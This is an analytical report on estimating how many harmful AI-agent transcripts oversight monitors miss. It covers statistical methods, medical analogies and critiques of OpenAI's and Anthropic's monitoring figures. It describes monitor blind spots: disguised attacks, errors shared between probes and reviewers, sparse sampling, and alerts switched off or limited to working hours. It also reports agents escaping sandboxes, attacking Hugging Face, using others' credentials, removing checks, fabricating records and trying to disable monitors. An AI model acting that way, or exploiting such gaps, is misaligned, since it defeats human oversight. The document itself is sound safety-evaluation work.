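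Prediction-powered inference reduces variance very little when positives are rare. At the best λ, the variance falls by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For rare positives, this is roughly the judge's recall multiplied by its precision. The judge in the example has a recall of 80% but a precision of 0.03%, so the variance falls by less than 0.1%. With λ set to one, using the judge raises the standard error from about 20 misses to about 950. To halve the variance, a judge with 80% recall would have to flag no more than about one harmless transcript in 100,000.

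If the human sample contains no misses, there is no measurable association in the data between the two sets of labels. The estimates of the best λ, the number of misses and the standard error are therefore all zero. The evaluator has to use the rule of three, as they would without a judge.

Statistical correction can't fully replace human labels. Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

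### Estimating recall from scores alone

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, propose a method that needs no new labels. It requires the classifier's scores to be calibrated, meaning that among cases with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% are positive. The expected number of positives in any group is then the sum of its scores, so

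estimated recall ≈ sum of scores of flagged cases ÷ sum of all scores

The method also produces an interval. It treats each label as a coin toss that lands on "positive" with probability equal to the case's score. The number of positives then follows the Poisson binomial distribution, a version of the binomial in which the probability can differ from toss to toss. If the scores of the unflagged transcripts in the running example add up to 20 and reviewers have confirmed the 80 flagged positives, the 95% interval for recall is about 73% to 87%. This interval is much narrower than the one from the random audit and requires no reading of unflagged transcripts.

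Kivimäki and colleagues prove that their estimates have little or no bias if the scores are calibrated on the traffic being monitored, and warn that the estimates may be biased otherwise. The interval accounts for the coin tosses but not for errors in the scores. If the monitor's scores for unflagged transcripts are too high by an average of 0.01 percentage points, their sum rises from 20 to 120 and the estimated recall falls to 40%. If the scores are too low for disguised attacks, the estimated recall is too high.

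Standard checks would miss such errors. Kivimäki and colleagues measure calibration by sorting cases by score into 20 groups of equal size and averaging the gap between each group's predicted and actual rates. In the example, each group would hold 50,000 transcripts, and an average gap of 0.01 percentage points would look like nearly perfect calibration. To check whether the true rate among low-scoring transcripts is 0.002% or 0.012%, reviewers would still have to do the audit that the method was supposed to replace and find harmful transcripts in that group.

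#### Labels from rules of thumb

Experts' rules of thumb can also provide labels with little effort. In *Evaluating Alarm Classifiers with High-confidence Data Programming*, Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues (2022) used them to evaluate systems that suppress unimportant hospital alarms. They collected rules from clinicians, such as treating an alarm as actionable if the heart rate is high. A program combined the rules into a label and a confidence for each alarm. The evaluation used only the high-confidence labels, and the resulting performance bounds allowed for errors in both the labels and the confidence.

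On five data sets from a children's hospital, the bounds almost always contained the sensitivity and specificity calculated from manual labels. But the bounds are reliable only if the classifier performs about as well on confidently labelled cases as on the rest, and in Corbin and colleagues' simulations the classifier did better on easy cases. A monitor's designers may well have built it on the same rules, and it would then already catch most of the harmful transcripts that the rules confidently identify. Only misses that people have labelled could show whether it performs worse on other harmful transcripts.

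### Ranking false alarms from known safe cases

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to put likely false alarms at the front of the review queue. Across four combinations of monitors and test sets, with 510 alarms in all, 39% to 58% of the alarms concerned safe transcripts. False and genuine alarms had similar scores, so raising the threshold would not have separated them.

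Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on known members of one class and a mixed, unlabelled pool. Here the known members are safe transcripts that the monitor passed, and the pool is the transcripts it flagged, some of them wrongly. A model trained naively on this data would therefore mostly learn to repeat the monitor's decisions.

To counter this, Yan and colleagues shift the known safe examples towards the boundary between alarms and non-alarms, and reduce the training penalty for alarms that look plausibly safe. They train several rankers, combine their orderings in a single model, and adjust the final queue using similarities between transcripts. The area under the precision–recall curve averaged 0.64, between 5 and 17 points above eight competing methods. Because the rankers are looking for false alarms, random ordering would score roughly 0.39 to 0.58, depending on the setting.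 The first 5% of the queue contained a third more false alarms than the first 5% of the best competitor's queue.

The method assumes that the adjusted safe examples resemble false alarms. People would still need to confirm genuine alarms to choose a safe cutoff. Without those confirmed alarms, reviewers who dismiss the front of the queue unread could discard some of the 80 harmful transcripts the monitor caught. The ranking covers only alarms, so it provides no information about the 20 harmful transcripts the monitor missed.

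An evaluator could reverse the roles and train on known harmful transcripts, with the unflagged traffic as the unlabelled pool. The simplest methods, such as the one Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. In the running example, 80 of the 90 known harmful transcripts are known because the monitor flagged them. A model trained on those 90 would mainly learn what the monitor's catches look like. Its only evidence about the harmful transcripts the monitor missed would be the ten that users escalated.

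## Can planted, reported or past cases stand in for future ones?

A random audit rarely finds enough misses to estimate recall precisely, so evaluators often get harmful transcripts from other sources. They can create transcripts, collect ones that people report, or reuse ones from earlier months. Each source supports a claim about a monitor's future recall only under an assumption about how its cases compare with future ones.

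| Source of positives | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Planted or simulated cases | The monitor catches them as often as it will catch real ones |
| Cases reported through a second channel | People report caught and missed cases at the same rate |
| Past cases | The monitor will catch future harmful cases as often as it would catch these |

### Planted and simulated cases

Evaluators can plant as many harmful cases as they have the resources to make, and they know the true labels. This removes the shortage of positives and most of the label error, but the planted cases may not resemble real ones.

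Suppose the harm is blatant in 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts in the running example, and the monitor flags 76 of those, or 95%. In the other 20, the agent disguises what it is doing, and the monitor flags four, or 20%. An evaluator who knows only about the blatant kind plants 400 such cases, and the monitor flags 380. The exact 95% interval for recall is 92% to 97%, well above the true recall of 80%. With 4,000 planted cases and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to 94% to 96%. The interval is correct for blatant cases made in this way, but planting more of them provides no information about disguised ones.

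An evaluator who plants both kinds can combine the results:

recall = sum over kinds of (share of real positives × recall on that kind)

Here that is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. But the shares refer to all real positives, including the missed ones. Only four of the 80 flagged transcripts are disguised, a share of 5%, while the true share is 20%. Dividing each kind's catches by its recall corrects this, because 76 ÷ 0.95 = 80 and 4 ÷ 0.20 = 20. But if the monitor catches 20% of planted disguised cases and only 10% of real ones, the four catches represent 40 disguised transcripts instead of 20. If the monitor never catches a certain kind, there are no catches to scale up, so the estimate leaves that kind out.

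In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, November 2026), the measured miss rate of a former production monitor ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how the test cases were produced. An interval calculated from one kind of test case would leave out this variation.

An agent in a simulated case may notice that its environment is artificial. OpenAI warns, in a post on how it measures alignment, that environments which seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as tests. It also compared tests with real use for models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the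 tests were useful for ranking models even though the rates did not carry over. The comparison measured how often models misbehave, but similar distortion could affect a monitor's recall, because an agent that suspects a test may write a different transcript.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers call it spectrum bias when a test's measured accuracy depends on which patients a study includes. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) demonstrated it with a dipstick test for urinary tract infections in 366 adults. Before the test, doctors estimated each patient's probability of infection from their symptoms. The test's recall was 92% among the 107 patients with an estimated probability above 50%, who had many typical symptoms, and 56% among the other 259. The laboratory, the test and the definition of infection were the same for both groups.

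Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, explain such differences by assuming that a test detects only people whose disease is above a threshold. The test's recall is then the share of patients above that threshold. The researchers modelled a cheap tuberculosis test that detects only people with many bacteria in their airways.

| People tested | Standard for having tuberculosis | Recall |
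|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Sputum culture | 33% |
| People with a cough | Sputum culture | 55% |
| People who seek care for symptoms | Sputum culture | 68% |
| People who seek care for symptoms | A less sensitive molecular test | 80% |

The test is the same in every row. People with more bacteria are more likely to cough and to see a doctor, so each selection removes patients the test would have missed. The last row shows that measured recall also depends on the reference label. If reviewers count a transcript as harmful only when the harm is obvious, a monitor that catches obvious harm will seem to have high recall.

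Researchers who create their own positives can cause the same bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory study in which police officers tried to recognise people who had taken drugs. For every drug given at different doses, the officers were less accurate at the lower dose. But the study highlighted accuracy figures from people who had received three and six times the usual prescription. Two field studies included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired.

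Results for Galleri, a cancer blood test, show how the choice of cases can affect a much larger evaluation. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* (Sasieni, Swanton and Neal, 2025) reports that the test was positive in 51.5% of patients whom doctors had already diagnosed with cancer. Its recall was 17% for stage I cancers, 40% for stage II, 77% for stage III and 90% for stage IV. In PATHFINDER, which tested people first and then followed them for a year, the test led to the diagnosis of 36 cancers and missed 86, a recall of 29.5%.

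Part of the gap may come from how the two kinds of study define a miss. Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test*, report a recall of 39.3% in PATHFINDER 2, a larger follow-up study. They warn against comparing such figures directly with those from diagnosed patients, because a follow-up study counts any cancer diagnosed within 12 months of a negative test as a miss. Recall also depends heavily on the mix of cancers, and it rose to 54.9% when they left out breast and prostate cancers.

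The false positive rate hardly changed between the settings. It was 0.5% in the early studies and between 0.4% and 0.5% in each round of a later trial (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test in the randomized controlled NHS-Galleri trial*). Similarly, evaluators of a monitor can measure false positives on plenty of real harmless traffic, so artificial cases mainly make the recall estimate less reliable.

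### Hard planted cases as a conservative bound

Planted cases do not have to be typical if they are harder to catch than real ones, because the monitor's recall on them is then a lower bound on its real recall. The bound can hold even when the mix of real cases is unknown, because overall recall is a weighted average over the kinds of harm and so cannot be lower than recall on the hardest kind. In the running example, this gives a bound of 20% whatever the share of disguised transcripts, which is far below the true recall of 80%.

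The evaluator would have to show that the planted cases include a kind at least as hard to catch as any that will occur in real traffic, and that within each kind, the planted cases are no easier to catch than real ones. Effort alone does not establish the second point, because planted cases can contain features that real ones lack. Griffin and colleagues note that these features can make the measured miss rate too high or too low.

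They also describe a dilemma about how hard to make the planted cases. If the cases are very hard, the monitor may miss many of them, and evaluators may be tempted to dismiss the result as unrealistic. If the cases are easier, it is difficult to argue that they are conservative. An evaluator can reduce the temptation by deciding before the test which result would count against the monitor. Justifying easier cases is more difficult and requires some evidence about real cases.

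Comparing planted cases with independently discovered real ones can provide evidence that the planted cases are harder to catch. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of the planted cases and all of ten real ones. If its recall on real cases were also 60%, it would catch all ten only 0.6% of the time, so the planted cases are probably harder. If it catches 90% of the planted cases, the same comparison provides very little evidence, because a monitor with 90% recall on real cases would catch all ten 35% of the time. A few real cases, if they are a fair sample, can therefore support a low lower bound on recall much more easily than a high one.

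### Cases reported through a second channel

Users and employees sometimes report harmful transcripts without knowing whether the monitor flagged them. Let N be the unknown total number of harmful transcripts, n₁ the number the monitor flagged, n₂ the number people reported, and m the number in both groups. If reporting is unrelated to flagging, the flagged share of the reported cases should be about the same as the flagged share of all harmful cases:

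m ÷ n₂ ≈ n₁ ÷ N

The left side is therefore an estimate of recall. Solving for N gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Ecologists use this capture–recapture method to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, then check how many in a second catch carry the mark. Health researchers use it to estimate the size of hard-to-reach groups. According to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, they hand out memorable gifts, such as bright bracelets, and ask about them in a second survey.

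In the running example, suppose users report half of all harmful transcripts, 40 that the monitor flagged and 10 that it missed. The estimated recall is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, which is correct. The monitor flagged 80 harmful transcripts in all, so the estimated total is 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100, which is also correct.

With few reports, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of N tends to be too high, because an unusually small overlap raises it more than an unusually large one lowers it. If there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version reduces the bias and always gives a finite number:

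N ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

With ten reports, eight of them flagged, Lincoln–Petersen gives 100 and Chapman gives 98. (*Correspondence*, a published comment on a related method, leaves out the final −1, which changes the estimate by one case.)

If the monitor flagged all ten reported cases, both formulas give a total of 80, implying no misses. The evaluator then needs a bound, as after an audit that finds no misses. Catching all ten supports a recall of at least 74% with 95% confidence, so the monitor could have missed up to about 28 harmful transcripts. This bound holds only if the ten reports are a fair sample of all harmful cases.

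#### Four conditions

*Population Size Estimation* lists the strong assumptions behind the two-sample method. Applied to a monitor, they are:

- The flags and the reports cover the same traffic over the same period.
- The evaluator can match every report to its transcript.
- Neither channel influences the other.
- Every harmful case has the same chance of a flag and the same chance of a report.

Failed matches between reports and transcripts make recall look too low. If 40 of 50 reports concern flagged transcripts but the evaluator cannot link five of those 40 to their transcripts, those five count as misses and the estimate falls from 80% to 70%.

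An operator might warn a user about a flagged transcript, and the user might then report it. This link between the channels makes the overlap too large and the estimated recall too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* suggests a similar link between hospital records and disease registers, because the doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who notify the register. If a monitor blocks harmful actions before users see any damage, users will report fewer of the flagged cases, and the estimated recall will be too low.

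#### Conspicuous cases

Even if neither channel influences the other, both may catch the same easy cases. The fourth condition is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for one of the two chances to be the same for every case. When both vary, the estimate converges to

true recall + covariance ÷ average reporting rate

The covariance is between the probability that the monitor flags a case and the probability that a user reports it. It is positive if conspicuous cases are more likely both to trigger the monitor and to attract a user's attention.

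The table applies this to the two kinds of transcript in the running example. The monitor still catches 95% of the 80 blatant transcripts and 20% of the 20 disguised ones, so its true recall is 80% in every row.

| Users report | Reported cases | Of which flagged | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of both kinds | 50 | 40 | 100 | 80% |
| Half of the blatant, a quarter of the disguised | 45 | 39 | 92 | 87% |
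| Half of the blatant, none of the disguised | 40 | 38 | 84 | 95% |
| A quarter of the blatant, half of the disguised | 30 | 21 | 114 | 70% |

In the third row, the evaluator would conclude that the monitor missed about four transcripts, when it missed 20. Using the exact lower bound does not correct this error, because with 38 catches out of 40, the bound on recall is still 85% at 95% confidence. The last row applies only if users notice disguised harm more often than blatant harm. That seems unlikely in most settings, but it could happen if a disguised theft leads to a large loss that someone investigates.

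Tuberculosis surveys provide a real example of the inflation. Kendall and colleagues cite surveys in which 42% of people with the disease reported symptoms and sputum microscopy detected 41%. If the two were independent, 17% of people with the disease would have had both, but 22% did. An evaluator who knew only about patients with symptoms would put the recall of microscopy at 22 ÷ 42, or 52%, instead of the true 41%, and would estimate the number of cases at 78% of the true total. Whooping cough surveillance has the same problem at several stages. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* explains that older patients and people with milder cases are less likely to be tested, to test positive and to appear in official reports.

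If the evaluator can sort cases by kind, capture–recapture works within each kind. In the second row of the table, the blatant cases give 76 × 40 ÷ 38 = 80 and the disguised ones give 4 × 5 ÷ 1 = 20, which add up to the correct total. But the estimate of 20 depends on a single overlapping case. The third row has no reports of disguised cases, so the method cannot estimate how many exist.

When the evaluator has good reason to think that both channels favour conspicuous cases, the estimated recall is best treated as an upper limit, apart from sampling error. A developer then cannot use it to support a claim of high recall, though a low estimate can count against such a claim.

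#### Adding a third channel

Evaluators with only two sources cannot test whether the sources are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out. A third source makes some checks possible. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity and small sample* compared three lists of breast cancer cases, from a tissue registry, medical team meetings and a screening programme. The three pairs of lists gave estimated totals of 958, 814 and 766. The highest came from the meetings and the screening programme, and a test showed that cases on one of these lists were less likely to be on the other. The researchers merged these two lists, compared the result with the registry, and obtained an estimate of 803 cases, with an interval of 794 to 813.

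An operator could use a second monitor as the third source. This would help if it relied on different evidence, such as network logs instead of the transcript. But cases that all three sources tend to miss would still be undercounted, and we cannot determine how many there are from the overlaps among known cases. A random audit avoids this problem but finds very few positives.

### Past cases

The main advantage of past incidents over planted cases is that they involve real harm. But future data can differ from past data in how often harm occurs, what kind it is, and which system the monitor watches.

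#### Changes in prevalence

If only prevalence changes, Bayes' rule gives the new precision, but it is hard to tell from the monitor's output whether anything else has changed. If confirmed catches fall from 80 to 40 a month, there may be half as many attacks, or the monitor may be catching half the share it used to. The flagged transcripts alone are not enough to tell which. The total number of flags is even less informative. Doubling the number of harmful transcripts would raise it from 2,000 to 2,080, and so would an increase in the false positive rate from 0.192% to 0.200%.

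Prevalence also seldom changes alone. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a family doctor who reads about a new test for bacterial infections. A study of hospital patients with clear infections, and of others without, found that the test had 97% recall and 97% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have an infection, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 78%. But in the general population, where more people have borderline illness, recall is 72% and specificity 92%, so precision is only 50%. The doctor's calculation used the right prevalence, but its recall and specificity came from a study of different patients.

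#### Changes in the kind of positive

If the kinds of harm stay the same and only their shares change, the evaluator can reweight the recall on each kind by its new share. Suppose attackers learn that blatant attacks fail, and half of next year's harmful transcripts are disguised. The same monitor's expected recall falls from 80% to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 58%. The evaluator needs a forecast of the new shares and a reliable recall figure for each kind. The figure for disguised cases may be hard to get when the archive contains few of them.

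Recall may also change within a broad category of cases. In the NHS-Galleri trial, which tested participants' blood once a year for three years, recall was 37.2% in the first round, 27.1% in the second and 26.7% in the third. Neal and colleagues explain that the first round includes cancers that had built up undiagnosed, while later rounds find cancers that have since developed or become detectable, or that earlier tests missed. Recall also fell within a group of 12 particularly deadly types of cancer, from 63.4% to 47.6% and then 50.7%, so adjusting only for that group's share of cancers would not have predicted the later results. A new monitor's recall may likewise be highest at first, if operators stop the easy attacks it finds and the harder ones continue.

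Reweighting cannot account for a kind of harm that has never occurred before, so the evaluator can only calculate a range for overall recall. If recall on familiar kinds is 80% and a quarter of future positives are of a new kind, overall recall is between 60% (if the monitor misses all of the new kind) and 85% (if it catches them all).

#### Changes in the monitored system

When an operator replaces the AI agent, both harmful and harmless transcripts may look different. The false positive rate is easy to measure again, because almost all the new traffic is harmless. Measuring recall requires harmful transcripts from the new agent, and at first there may be none. Running the monitor on the old agent's transcripts only measures its recall for the old agent.

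A partial solution is to put the new agent in situations that earlier agents faced. OpenAI takes de-identified conversations from real use and has different models continue from the same point. For agents that use tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses, based on recorded ones. This keeps the users and tasks constant, which makes models easier to compare. But the simulated responses may contain inconsistencies that show the agent it is being tested, and the new agent may never cause harm in the situations where the old one did. OpenAI says that evidence that gave confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

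Replacing the monitor creates a different problem, because the old monitor affected which cases entered the archive. Suppose a new monitor would catch 76 of the 80 harmful transcripts that the old one flagged and 16 of the 20 that it missed. The new monitor's recall would be 92%, compared with 80% for the old one.

| Test cases | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The old monitor's 80 catches | 100% | 95% |
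| Those 80 and ten misses reported by users, eight of which the new monitor catches | 89% | 93% |
| All 100 harmful transcripts | 80% | 92% |

The better monitor looks worse when both monitors are tested only on cases the old one caught. Adding the reported misses corrects the ranking in this example, but the estimates for both monitors are still too high and the estimated difference between them is too small.

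### Tuning and testing on the same positives

Developers also use past cases to improve the monitor, which then usually does better on those cases than on new ones. Suppose an operator has ten known positives that are a fair sample of future ones, and sets the threshold just low enough to flag all ten. Recall on those ten is 100% by construction. A new positive is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven scores, so there is a 1 in 11 chance that it scores lowest and the monitor misses it. Average recall on new cases is therefore 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

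As with the stopping rule by Lewis and colleagues, the exact lower bound of 74% is still valid because the operator decided in advance to flag all ten. The bound no longer holds if the operator tries several designs and reports the best result.

Suppose developers write ten versions of a monitor's instructions, each with a true recall of 80%, and test them all on the same 20 positives. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will catch 18.5 of the 20 on average, or 93%. The chance that at least one version catches all 20 is 11%, and that result would appear to establish a recall of at least 86% with 95% confidence. A single version chosen in advance has a 1.2% chance of catching all 20. Real versions of one monitor usually make similar errors, which reduces the overestimate, but developers may try many more than ten versions.

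Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing a medical test on one group of patients and evaluating it on another. When positives are rare, splitting them this way weakens the evaluation. If an operator has 20 known cases and uses ten for tuning, a perfect result on the other ten supports a claim of at least 74% recall, compared with at least 86% for a perfect result on all 20.

Cross-validation uses the cases more efficiently. In the threshold example, the operator leaves out one of the ten positives, sets the threshold on the other nine, checks whether the monitor flags the one left out, and repeats this for each positive. Only the lowest-scoring case fails, so the estimate is 90%, close to the true average of 91%. The operator has to repeat every tuning decision each time, including the choice between versions, and leave out transcripts from the same incident together. When attacks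 change, it is often better to tune on older incidents and test on newer ones, because this also tests whether the monitor's recall carries over to later cases.

A miss that developers use to repair a monitor also becomes tuning data. If they retrain the example monitor on the ten misses that users reported, it may flag all 90 known harmful transcripts. That would confirm that it now catches those ten, but the test would not include the other ten misses, which nobody has found.

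## What do AI developers' published monitoring figures establish?

Some AI developers have published figures from the monitors that check agents working inside their own companies. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work). It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity, and it flagged every case that employees reported independently.

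All of these figures cover only cases that the monitor flagged. Estimating recall also requires a count of the harmful trajectories that the monitor passed.

### No alerts at the highest severity

If a monitor raises none of its most severe alerts across ten million trajectories, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three in ten million on the rate of those alerts. The same bound would also apply to the rate of the most severe events if every such event triggered that alert.

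If only a share r of these events triggers a top-level alert, the chance that k independent events trigger none is (1 − r)^k. The table shows the largest k for which this chance is above 5%.

| Share of severe events that trigger a top-level alert | Severe events still plausible after zero alerts |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0% | no limit |

The count of zero is compatible with every row. It also means OpenAI has no real events of this kind on which to measure r, so the evidence about r has to come from planted cases.

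The monitor may also flag an event but give it the wrong severity rating. If an agent describes an act of sabotage as routine clean-up, the monitor might rate it as moderate. People could reread all 1,000 moderate alerts to find such mistakes, but they would still miss events that raised no alert.

The figures are more informative about false alarms. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts in at least ten million trajectories, so even if every alert was false, its false positive rate at moderate severity is no more than about 0.01%, compared with 0.19% in the running example. However, a monitor with a very high threshold would also raise few alerts, and it would miss more harm.

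The count of 1,000 alerts doesn't show how many were genuine. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review, not that the agent disobeyed its instructions. Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million tasks by coding agents. According to a comparison of three developers by the news site Diario TI (2026), the company found that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, not hostile intent. If an agent deletes the wrong files by mistake, that is a positive for a monitor meant to catch harmful actions but a negative for one meant to catch sabotage. Two developers could therefore report very different precision for the same alerts.

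### Agreement with employee reports

The employee reports are a second detection channel, as in capture–recapture, and the monitor also caught every case that employees reported. If the reports were a fair sample of all misbehaviour, ten would support a recall of at least 74%, and 59 a recall of at least 95%. But employees and the monitor probably both detect conspicuous cases more easily, so the monitor could catch every reported case and still miss most disguised ones.

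The comparison is still useful for detecting major failures. For example, if the monitor had stopped receiving one team's transcripts, that team's reports would probably have included some cases the monitor had not flagged.

The overlap also shows how much employees notice. Suppose 100 of the monitor's alerts were genuine and employees had independently reported five of those cases. Even if they also reported 5% of the cases the monitor missed, there would be a 36% chance that they reported none of 20 misses. At 95% confidence, the absence of such reports would be compatible with as many as 58 misses. A developer that publishes agreement between employee reports and monitor alerts should therefore also publish the number of reports and the share of genuine alerts that employees had noticed.

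### A random 5% of the traffic that the probes clear

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described an expanded system with four layers. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on the announcement, outlines them:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
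- Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the full history and run code.
- Layer 3, for sensitive workloads, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. This is the same sampling rate as in the earlier audit of 49,900 unflagged transcripts, so each miss in the sample again represents 20. If the later layers confirm A harmful cases among those the probes flagged and B in the random sample, then

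estimated recall of the probes = A ÷ (A + 20 × B)

The sampling is continuous, which helps with the shortage of positives. Suppose the probes had the same recall as the example monitor and the system processed ten million transcripts, 1,000 of them harmful. The probes would flag 800 and miss 200, and the random sample would include about ten of those misses. With perfect labels, ten misses would give a 95% interval for recall of about 69% to 89%. OpenAI would have to keep the probes unchanged while it collected those ten, or the estimate would combine results from different versions.

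#### Misses that the probes and the reviewer share

The labels in this audit come from the later layers, so a harmful case that the layer 1 reviewer passes counts as harmless. As with human reviewers, these errors cancel out if the reviewer overlooks the same share of the harmful cases the probes flag as of those they miss. In the table, the probes flag 80 of 100 harmful transcripts, and the reviewer recognises 76 of those 80. Only the number it recognises among the other 20 varies.

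| Probe misses the reviewer would recognise | Estimated probe misses, on average | Estimated recall of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 19 | 80% |
| 5 of 20 | 5 | 94% |
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 100% |

The probes' true recall is 80% in every row, and the reviewer passes only 76 or 77 of the 100 harmful transcripts to the investigating agent. The sample can be used to estimate how many harmful transcripts the probes miss but the reviewer would catch, but it doesn't reveal those that both miss.

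The two layers may share fewer errors than two AI judges reading the same text, because the probes use the model's internal activity and the reviewer uses what the agent wrote and did. OpenAI could test this by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewer cleared, but they would need to read many to get a precise estimate. If they read one in 100 of the cleared transcripts from the 5% sample, each transcript would have a 0.05% chance of being included, and each miss they found would count as 2,000 in the estimate.

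Some of the most important traffic skips the probes and goes directly to the reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, it comes from OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which its most advanced models learn by trial and error, and from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. The 5% sample cannot measure misses in these workloads, because any misses there are the reviewer's own. Measuring them would require auditing the traffic the reviewer clears.

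### A replay and a live detection

Diario TI reports that no misalignment monitors were active during the cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack therefore revealed a gap in what OpenAI monitored but provided no evidence about how well its monitors worked.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared.

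The replay is good evidence that the new system recognises this attack early enough for people to act. Catching one attack out of one supports a recall of at least 5% with 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes the attack is representative, but OpenAI expanded the system in response to this one. The result also combines the effects of improving the monitors and extending them to evaluations. Replaying the attack with the monitors OpenAI was already using elsewhere in July would show how much each change contributed.

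In September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the network's settings to reach the live internet. The new system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is better evidence than the replay in one respect, because nobody chose the case in advance. But a list of the monitor's own catches cannot show its recall, which also depends on the cases it missed.

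Similarly, an average detection time of 15 minutes over the incidents that a system caught quickly leaves out those that nobody has found yet. The time until a person responds also depends on which workload is being monitored. Diario TI reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reach the responsible staff only during working hours, and that alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off. An agent's action can therefore count as detected even if nobody is there to stop it.

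OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated incidents. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors. Such tests can provide many more positives than real incidents do. Calculating recall from them requires the number of attempts of each kind and the number caught.

#### What observation leaves out

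In a post of 3 December 2026 on measuring alignment, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. When a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI cannot observe what the model would have done without it, which is the selective labels problem. Internal traffic also reflects the work of OpenAI's own researchers, so a failure rate measured there may not apply to customers.

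OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misalignment as training progresses. A falling rate could mean that the model misbehaves less or that it has become harder to catch. OpenAI could distinguish the two by testing the monitor at each stage on new planted cases of misalignment written to match the current model's style. If the monitor's recall on these cases stayed constant, a fall in flags would be more convincing evidence of better behaviour.

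OpenAI uses auditor agents to find failures that are too rare for routine monitoring. These agents change a model's task or environment, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the agents look for situations that provoke it. Ten failures in 1,000 attempts would not imply a 1% failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also tests whether its safeguards would detect these failures, which then serve as planted cases drawn from the model's own behaviour.

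### Sampling 0.2% of the traffic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026 with data up to 15 July. According to Diario TI, an automated system reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, but for some of the traffic it covers only a 0.2% sample. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) gives the same rate and adds that all the cybersecurity incidents discussed in the report occurred in that traffic.

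If a system draws each transcript independently with probability f, the chance that it draws at least one of the n transcripts in an incident is

1 − (1 − f)^n

For f = 0.2%, this reaches 95% when n is about 1,500. The table compares the 0.2% rate with the 5% rate that OpenAI uses for traffic its probes clear.

| Transcripts in the incident | Chance that a 0.2% sample includes one | Chance that a 5% sample includes one | Sampling rate needed for a 95% chance |
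|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 2% | 40% | 26% |
| 100 | 18% | 99% | 3% |
| 500 | 63% | nearly 100% | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 95% | nearly 100% | 0.2% |

A monitor can miss harm in the transcripts it reads. If it flags 80% of the harmful ones, the incident must include about 1,870 transcripts to have a 95% chance of being detected. The calculation also assumes that transcripts are drawn independently. If the system selects whole sessions and one session contains the entire incident, the chance of drawing the incident is 0.2%, however many transcripts it includes.

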